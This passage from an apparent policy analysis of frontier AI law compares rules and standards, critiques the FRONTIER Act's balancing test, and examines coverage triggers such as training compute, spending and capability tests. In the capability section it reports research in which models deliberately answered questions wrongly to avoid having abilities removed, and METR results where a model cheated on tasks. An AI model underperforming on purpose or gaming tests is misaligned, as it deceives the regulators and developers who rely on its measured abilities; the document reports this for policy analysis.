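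Courts may clarify what a flexible standard requires too late. This is tolerable for car accidents, because courts hear thousands of cases a year and other drivers and their insurers can learn from them. With catastrophic AI risks, the first informative case might be the catastrophe itself. The threat of paying damages afterwards also does little to deter a company if the harm would far exceed its assets, as Steven Shavell showed in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A legislature can reduce the problem by having a regulator apply the standard before the developer acts, much as the new policy on life sciences research requires reviewers to judge some experiments before they receive funding. The regulator would need enough expert staff to judge quickly.

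Developers also know far more about their models than any regulator does. This is a problem for rules, since an ill-informed regulator will write bad ones, but it is a bigger problem for standards. Officials need to understand the problem well enough only when they write or revise a rule, whereas to enforce a standard they have to win the argument in every case against a company that holds most of the evidence.

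Commercial pressure can also weaken a flexible standard. An employee who has to decide, a week before a planned release, whether security is "reasonable" has an obvious reason to say yes. Even without a deadline, a company can read an open-ended duty narrowly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) cites the developer xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms. He sees no realistic way under that law to make xAI match the detail its competitors typically provide.

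By these arguments, fixed rules are better for things that are easy to measure and change slowly, such as who may open the weights, what the access logs must record, how soon a developer must report a theft, and how quickly an employee must be able to disconnect a model. A flexible standard is better for the choice of security measures, because thieves adapt, but only if someone outside the company applies the standard before the model is in use.

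### Starting with principles and adding rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues recommended that policymakers start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would closely oversee how developers interpreted these principles, and governments would urgently build up the expertise needed for this oversight. As knowledge improved, the requirements would probably become more specific.

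The proposal depends on the explicit assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also treats precision as a matter of degree, so a legislature could set precise rules for incident reporting from the start while leaving model testing to principles.

One objection to starting with broad principles is that companies will use the early, vague period to set their own terms. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organizations and several individuals urged Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories did not discuss the proposal by Schuett and his colleagues, and a government could set binding principles as well as binding rules. But they argued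 that technology companies have shown they cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with letting developers decide at first how to meet a broad principle.

Britain's experience with principles-based banking regulation counts mainly against adopting principles without close oversight, which Schuett and his colleagues also oppose. In 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, announced that it would rely more on broad principles. That September, savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that the FSA supervised, and the government nationalized it the following February. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles, but the FSA's own review found that its staff had supervised the bank too little.

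American states have taken a similar risk by adopting broad planning duties before building much capacity to judge the plans. Bullock points out that Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it. New York's financial regulator can write some rules, but he doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could. If the oversight never develops, officials won't gain the experience they would need to write good rules later.

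### The FRONTIER Act's balancing test

A bill now in Congress shows how hard it can be to prove that anyone has broken a standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed private organizations would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill contains fixed rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, but its central test is a very open standard.

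Under the definition, precautions are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

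To show that a model fails this test, an assessor would need estimates of its benefits and of the risk that remains after precautions, and a way to compare deaths with dollars. The definition provides no method for any of these. It doesn't specify whether the benefits include the developer's profits, or how far into the future to count them. The risk is even harder to estimate, because there have been too few catastrophes to calculate a rate. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the expected harm is $2 billion and the model passes, while if the other puts it at 2%, the expected harm is $40 billion and the model fails.

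A disaster would not settle the matter either, since an event with a probability of 0.1% sometimes happens. Better evidence would be a test in which outsiders defeated the safeguards, a series of near misses, or internal documents in which the developer's staff estimated that the risk exceeded the benefits. Each would support a finding about risk, but an assessor would still have to weigh that risk against the benefits.

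The test also has a flaw that agreeing on the figures would not fix. It compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a very useful model can be very dangerous and still pass. In negligence cases, courts usually consider each precaution separately. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is at fault for failing to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. For example, a model might have $30 billion in benefits and $20 billion in expected harm, and its developer might be able to reduce that harm to $2 billion by spending $100 million. Under Hand's approach the developer should spend the money, even though the model is already acceptable under the FRONTIER Act's definition. A drafter could fix this by also requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely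 to prevent.

Failing the test would not itself bring a penalty. In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the penalty clause covers duties such as hiring an assessor, granting it access and responding to its reports. A developer that receives a list of recommended corrections has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. If the developer replied that it would do very little, the assessor could issue a critical opinion, but nothing in the section would clearly compel the developer to do more. Bullock criticized an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, for leaving unclear what happens if a developer's precautions are inadequate.

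Assessors face a more direct sanction. The government must revoke their licenses if models they verified fall short, unless they identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems but little power to make developers fix them.

The bill's strongest remedy is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue to suspend or restrict a model only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says this procedure is the only way any federal actor could restrict a model on that ground. A long gap may separate an unacceptable risk from an imminent one, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing such gaps early. The bill adds to the uncertainty by defining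 "imminent" to cover a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this could include any foreseeable and material risk that exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost redundant.

Supporters see the bill's flexibility as its main strength. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing assessors instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law, and Fathom argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. These are good reasons to let testing methods evolve, but weaker reasons to leave the target so vague. Congress could, for example, set a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe and still let assessors choose how to estimate it.

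The wording may change. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, 2026, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. According to the summary, the revised bill would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared by November 29, so the July definition was still the latest published wording. If the July bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

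### Combining rules and standards

A drafter can also use both forms in one duty. Here is an invented example about the theft of weights:

> A developer shall log every person and program that reads the weights, and shall take reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights. If an unauthorized person obtains a copy, a court shall presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer that has passed the regulator's theft test within the past six months is deemed to have taken reasonable care, unless it knew of a weakness that the test missed.

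The first sentence sets a minimum with a rule and adds a standard above it. The developer must keep the log even if it thinks other precautions are enough, and it cannot claim that the log alone is enough. American courts have long required more care than an industry normally takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The risk of setting a minimum is that developers will do no more than that, which is likely if nobody enforces the standard.

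The second sentence creates a rebuttable presumption, so the developer has to produce its security records or lose the case. Without the presumption, the regulator would have to reconstruct the developer's security from records that the developer controls. The EU uses a similar device to decide which models its strictest duties cover. It presumes that they cover any model trained with more compute than a set threshold, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

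The last sentence is a safe harbor, meaning a set of conditions that guarantees compliance with a standard. Under a well-known one in American health privacy law, a hospital that wants to share patient data without treating it as protected information can either have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or delete 18 types of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers. Many organizations would prefer the list because it is cheaper and more predictable.

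But a safe harbor can keep protecting bad practice after the technology changes. The health privacy rules partly deal with this by withdrawing the protection if the hospital actually knows that someone could still identify a patient from the remaining data. The invented duty copies that exception and adds a six-month expiry date. But a developer that learns of a weakness then loses its protection, so it may prefer not to look for weaknesses. A drafter could counter this by giving the developer a short period, perhaps 30 days, to fix any weakness it finds and reports.

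### How vague American law can be

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, federal courts can strike down a law as too vague if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts are more tolerant of economic regulation with civil penalties, partly because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act, as the Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). They are stricter about criminal penalties and laws that affect speech. A civil duty of reasonable care over model weights should therefore survive a vagueness challenge, especially since courts have applied similar duties for well over a century.

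A risk-based duty in an AI law is less likely to be struck down if judges must decide whether a particular model, with particular safeguards, created a substantial risk than if they must assess a typical model of that type. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause made judges imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that require judges to assess the risk created by a person's actual conduct.

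The FRONTIER Act's prison terms of up to 10 years apply only to willful violations of an emergency order, which must describe the restrictions and set a timeline for compliance. Imprisoning someone for failing the Act's balancing test would probably be open to challenge, but the Secretary's order turns that standard into something close to a rule for one company before anyone can be punished. A regulator that changes its reading of a standard should give similar warning. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the agency had tightened its indecency policy without notifying them first.

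A separate doctrine, nondelegation, limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is usually easy to do. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a challenge over fees that telecommunications companies pay to support phone and internet access. Some justices want a stricter test, but a direction to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks would probably pass the current one.

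In *Consumers' Research*, the challengers also objected that the agency relied on a private company to calculate the fees, but the Court accepted this because the agency kept the final decision. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors make findings and recommendations, but only the Secretary can order a developer to stop. A drafter who wanted to make an assessor's recommendations binding should let the developer appeal to a government official. Otherwise, a court might object that a private company was exercising government power.

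In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, ending 40 years in which federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still expressly give an agency power to define a term or fill in details, and courts then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Explicit wording matters even more for decisions with vast economic and political consequences, which have required clear authorization from Congress since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Bullock raises the same concern about the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, arguing that a clear power to enforce would be far better than hoping an agency could derive one from general rulemaking authority.

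Two current bills differ in how clearly they let officials fill in the details. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Homeland Security Department to write the rules for the bill's shutdown duty within 90 days of enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because that is an express delegation, courts should give the department some room in deciding the details. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets officials set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for assessments, and define when a change to a model is substantial. But it does not expressly let them define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If a developer and the government disagreed about which benefits count, a judge might well make the final decision. Congress could avoid that by adding a sentence authorizing the agency to define benefits and risks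 by regulation.

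## Deciding which AI systems are covered

Lawmakers have to decide which AI systems a duty covers. A student who trains a small model for a class shouldn't have to protect it with guards and a fence. But a developer whose model can break into banks' computer systems shouldn't be exempt because its sales are modest. Lawmakers have used or proposed four triggers: the compute used in training, the developer's finances, the model's performance in tests, and an official's decision to designate it. CSIS found that frontier AI laws and commitments have converged on what developers must do, but not on what the rules should cover.

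| Trigger | What someone measures | Who measures it | When the answer is available | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer; a cloud company's records can confirm it | Approximately before training, exactly afterwards | Stop just below the line, or train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Money | Revenue or spending in a year | The developer's accountants | After the year ends, or earlier if planned spending counts | Move the work to a separate company with few sales |
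| Tested capability | Performance on chosen tasks | The developer, an outside evaluator or the government | After some training, and sometimes only after release | Test badly, or not at all |
| Designation | Whatever the law tells the official to consider | A regulator | When the regulator decides | Withhold information, lobby or sue |

### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data it learns from:

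> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

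The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.8 × 10^24, below both.

Estimates of training compute should include only the parameters that process each token. This matters because many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. An official who used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6.0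 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

An inspector can check the developer's figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about 69 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A cloud company's bills would show whether the developer had rented that many chips for that long.

A compute threshold also lets legal duties start before a dangerous model exists, because developers have to plan their compute and can usually tell before training whether they will cross the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this once worked well. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This took scarce chips and energy that regulators could track, and researchers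 could roughly predict how much better a larger model would be.

*California SB 53* (2025) uses both training compute and revenue to decide who is covered. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later training as well as the original run. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

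Read literally, these definitions can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and sells it to an unrelated company, which uses another 6 × 10^25 to improve it. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. A drafter could close this gap by making the last company to train the model responsible for the total.

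The law must also define which compute counts as training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan list several unsettled cases in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Developers often use one model to generate training data, called synthetic data, for another. They may also restart a failed run from an earlier point or try techniques that don't improve the model. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training may never end. The EU act's introductory recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data. California's definition mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but not synthetic data, so the same model could have a different compute total under each law.

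### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers from a more capable one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill without repeating the work that produced it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from its own much larger R1. The student scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

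By the formula above, the student's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and training on R1's outputs added well under 1%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the omission of the teacher's training from a student's total the "distillation loophole". Closing this loophole would not always bring a student over the EU threshold. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, and adding V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations to the student's gives a total of roughly 7 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models.

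A developer may distill a student model from a teacher model without permission from the teacher's developer. Anthropic's June policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), asks governments to create channels for reporting unauthorized distillation and to require developers to watch for it in their own models. If someone distills a model in secret, others will find it hard to establish the student's true compute total.

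Training done after pretraining has also weakened the link between compute and capability. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share used by later training at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can add a lot of capability per unit of compute. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so compute may still be a reasonable guide to which developers are at the frontier, even if it is a poor way to rank individual models.

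A training total also leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore uses about 6 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to reason through 100,000 tokens before answering. Models trained to reason usually do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens, with no change in their training compute. A user can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

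Compute thresholds become too narrow as more efficient methods let developers train dangerous models below the threshold, and too broad as cheaper chips let them train ordinary models above it. Covering ordinary models mostly wastes the regulator's time, but missing a dangerous one could leave its developer with no duties at all. Compute is a bad way to decide that a model is safe, but it remains a good way to choose which models to examine first, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues.

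### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering developers based on how much they spend. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once a company is covered, the regulator can look at everything it does, including its work on models that would fall below any compute threshold.

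Their main argument is that a large part of the risk lies outside any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a skilled agent that lacks information about making biological weapons might be combined with a weak model trained on secret data about them. Both could pass under a rule that only requires assessing each model separately.

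They also argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators without a technical background can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. American law already regulates many banks and insurers according to their size, partly because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a sound product risky. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups.

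Spending works better than revenue for this purpose. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. A revenue test would miss such a company however capable its models became. The $50 million revenue floor in the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have had this flaw. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft applied the floor to every frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify the large ones.

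Spending also needs a careful definition. A company might buy $3 billion of chips in one year and spread the cost over five in its accounts. It might also receive computing time from an investor in exchange for shares and pay no cash. The sample text doesn't settle how to count either case. It also counts only research aimed at models comparable to typical human thinking, so lawyers could still argue about capability when working out which spending counts.

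For duties to restrict access to a model or contain it, the larger difficulty is that the weights can leave the company. A firm with 20 employees and a stolen or distilled copy may spend too little to be covered by a trigger based on the developer's spending. A developer trigger suits duties to plan, vet staff and report incidents, because these concern the whole organization. A duty to secure the weights should also apply to anyone who holds them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for this, since they want lawmakers to keep model-based rules but rely on them less.

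Some proposals combine the two approaches. Anthropic proposes covering a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. Its July 2025 proposal had no compute test and suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). The AI Kill Switch Act also uses a test of cost and revenue. Requiring both tests exempts small companies that train one large model and huge companies that train only small ones, but it also lets a developer avoid coverage by failing either test.

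### Testing what a model can do

A legal duty triggered by a model's capabilities would track the danger most closely if anyone could measure those capabilities reliably. Developers already use capability triggers in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer whose model reaches this threshold has promised to add safeguards before going further.

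OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation based on capability on September 9, 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's list includes common testing protocols and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. Stanciuc cautions that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

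The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to define capability in law. A summary quoted by MeriTalk (2026) describes superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, or how broad the range must be. Because individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a court would probably expect a more precise definition from Congress or the new agency the bill would create.

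Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal use almost the same phrase to define superintelligence in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), but the definition only guides what the Energy Department studies and reports to Congress. Their bill uses compute to decide which systems developers must submit to the department for testing.

A capability trigger also discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities, much as the risk of losing a safe harbor discourages them from looking for weaknesses. The model being tested may also distort the test results. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models a document warning that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Several models then gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly in other conditions.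 The experiment was artificial, but a legal threshold would create a similar situation if a model had information about it.

Even when a test is run honestly, the same model can get very different scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. If a law covered every model that scored above 80%, Astra's coverage would depend on the choice of harness. A trigger based on training compute would be unaffected, because the training was the same for both scores.

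ARC Prize treats the standard score as the fair one for comparing developers. A regulator has a different purpose and should usually care more about the higher score a model gets with a better harness (the software around it), because a thief or a customer could build one too. Even that score could rise if someone improves the harness further. The puzzles also don't measure danger, so a high score would at most be a reason to run more specific tests.

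METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mainly measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

For a containment duty, it is not obvious whether cheating on a test should count as a success or a failure. A model that cheats on a programming task has not shown that it can do the programming, but it may have shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in its surroundings, which containment is supposed to prevent. A regulator would do better to record cheating separately than to include it in an average score.

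Because of these problems, some people think capability triggers are premature. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models that independent testers judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that Amodei concedes the necessary capability measures are still in development. Desai said nobody can enforce a block on models above a threshold until those measures exist.

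Desai is right that a single score would make a poor legal boundary today. But much of the disagreement in these two cases comes from choices that a regulator could settle in advance, such as which harness to use and how to count cheating. The law already relies on artificial tests in other fields. Carmakers, for example, measure pollution over a set driving cycle, although real drivers behave differently. A developer might design for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. To make this harder, a regulator could keep some tasks secret and change them often.

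Lawmakers can allow for some of the remaining uncertainty by setting the trigger a safety margin below the capability that worries them. Suppose they are worried about models that can complete 100-hour tasks. METR's highest estimate for Sol was at least 24 times its lowest, so a margin that large would put the trigger at about four hours and cover many models that nobody is worried about. The regulator could use a much smaller margin if it first settled how to count cheating.

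Developers would also have to repeat the tests, since a model's abilities can change after the first result. They can change with more training, a new tool, a better harness or more computing power for each answer. The Great American AI Act draft included a similar provision, under which the outside verifier could have to supplement its earlier report if a model showed unexpected capabilities, according to Future of Privacy Forum. A test just before release is too late for a model that the developer already uses internally.

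The burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, no duty applies after an unclear result. If the developer must prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the duty remains, and the developer has a reason to pay for a better test. The developer also has less reason to avoid testing, because a lack of evidence no longer removes the duty. But nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible condition, so the law must specify how much testing is enough.

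### The European hybrid

The EU's AI Act uses both compute and capability to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest duties for such models. Under *Article 51*, these duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", which a model has if its capabilities are "high-impact", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

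Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a company planning to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the strict category. In its guidelines, the Commission expects these arguments to concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company might show that its model did badly on programming and science tests because it was trained mostly on translation.

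Below the threshold, the Commission has to show that a model should be covered. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the results of capability tests and the tools the model can use. They also include reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through reach or scaffolding, the software that helps a model carry out longer tasks.

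The presumption lets the Commission make an initial classification of models above the compute threshold with little work, but it helps much less with a distilled model that took 7 × 10^24 operations to train. The developer does not have to report that model under the compute presumption, so the Commission would first have to find it, then gather evidence and defend its decision.

Another weakness of the definition of capability is that it compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of with a fixed level of danger. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If three better models come out the following year, the first model may no longer match the most advanced, but it can still help the novice. A list of dangerous abilities would be a better test for duties of restraint than a ranking of models.

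Designation also depends on a regulator that is willing to use it and can defend it in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of American regulators designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four large firms, mostly insurers. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge set aside its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. The council had released the other three by the end of 2018. Some had changed their business, which may count as a success, but within about five years of the first designation, no firm was still covered.

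An invented trigger could borrow the European presumption and replace the ranking with a list:

> A model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the regulator finds that it has a listed dangerous ability. A developer may have a model exempted by showing, in tests that the regulator approves, that the model has none of the listed abilities, even with further training and the best available tools. The developer must repeat the tests after any substantial change, and at least every six months.

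The duty starts at a fixed compute figure, so nobody has to test a model before the law applies. Under the phrase "best available tools", the regulator would have to consider the higher of Astra's two scores if a listed ability depended on that kind of test. This phrase is also the vaguest part of the text, and the regulator would need to publish a list of tools to make it workable. The clause on further training matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can train them further.

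### Changing the trigger later

Any numerical trigger will need revision, but technical progress doesn't always push it in the same direction. EU rules require the European Commission to amend the EU thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mention both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because developers can build a dangerous model with fewer operations, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will exceed it. Legislators should say whether they are more worried about missing dangerous models or covering ordinary ones, or the official who revises the figure will have to guess.

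The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

California's procedure is weaker because only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. All three considerations favor measuring compute rather than capability. But the legislature also recognized in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk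 in the future, and a compute threshold is most likely to miss those models.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make revision harder still. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. If Congress did nothing, the old threshold would stay, even if the department considered it obsolete. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the procedure as a way to keep the threshold realistic, but it is hardly faster than passing an amendment.

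The bill shows how slowly Congress can move. Its sponsors introduced it in September 2025, and it was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position on the committee might help the bill get a hearing, but industry opposition could still stop it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

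The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and can change over time. The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI's director only recommend changes to key definitions each year from 2028. A regulator with the power to make the changes itself could respond to a new distillation method within months, though companies would be less certain about next year's duties.

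Congress can't simply copy the European procedure, in which either legislative body can block a change. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone. A US statute could instead let the agency's new figure take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law blocking it. The agency could then act on new evidence while Congress was busy or divided, and legislators who objected would need enough votes to stop the change.

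## Deciding where and when the duty applies

Once lawmakers have chosen a trigger, they must decide where and when the duty applies. Most laws tie a duty to a place or an event, such as a factory, a border crossing or a sale. But an AI model can become more dangerous while it stays on the same computers, and it can do harm far from them. English law has dealt with similar questions about reservoirs, explosives and animals in two quite different ways.

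### Reservoirs, shells and tigers

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, had contractors build a reservoir near old mine workings. The water broke through disused shafts and flooded a mine run by Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made him pay for the damage. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who puts land to an unusual use by collecting something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable when it does, however careful he was.

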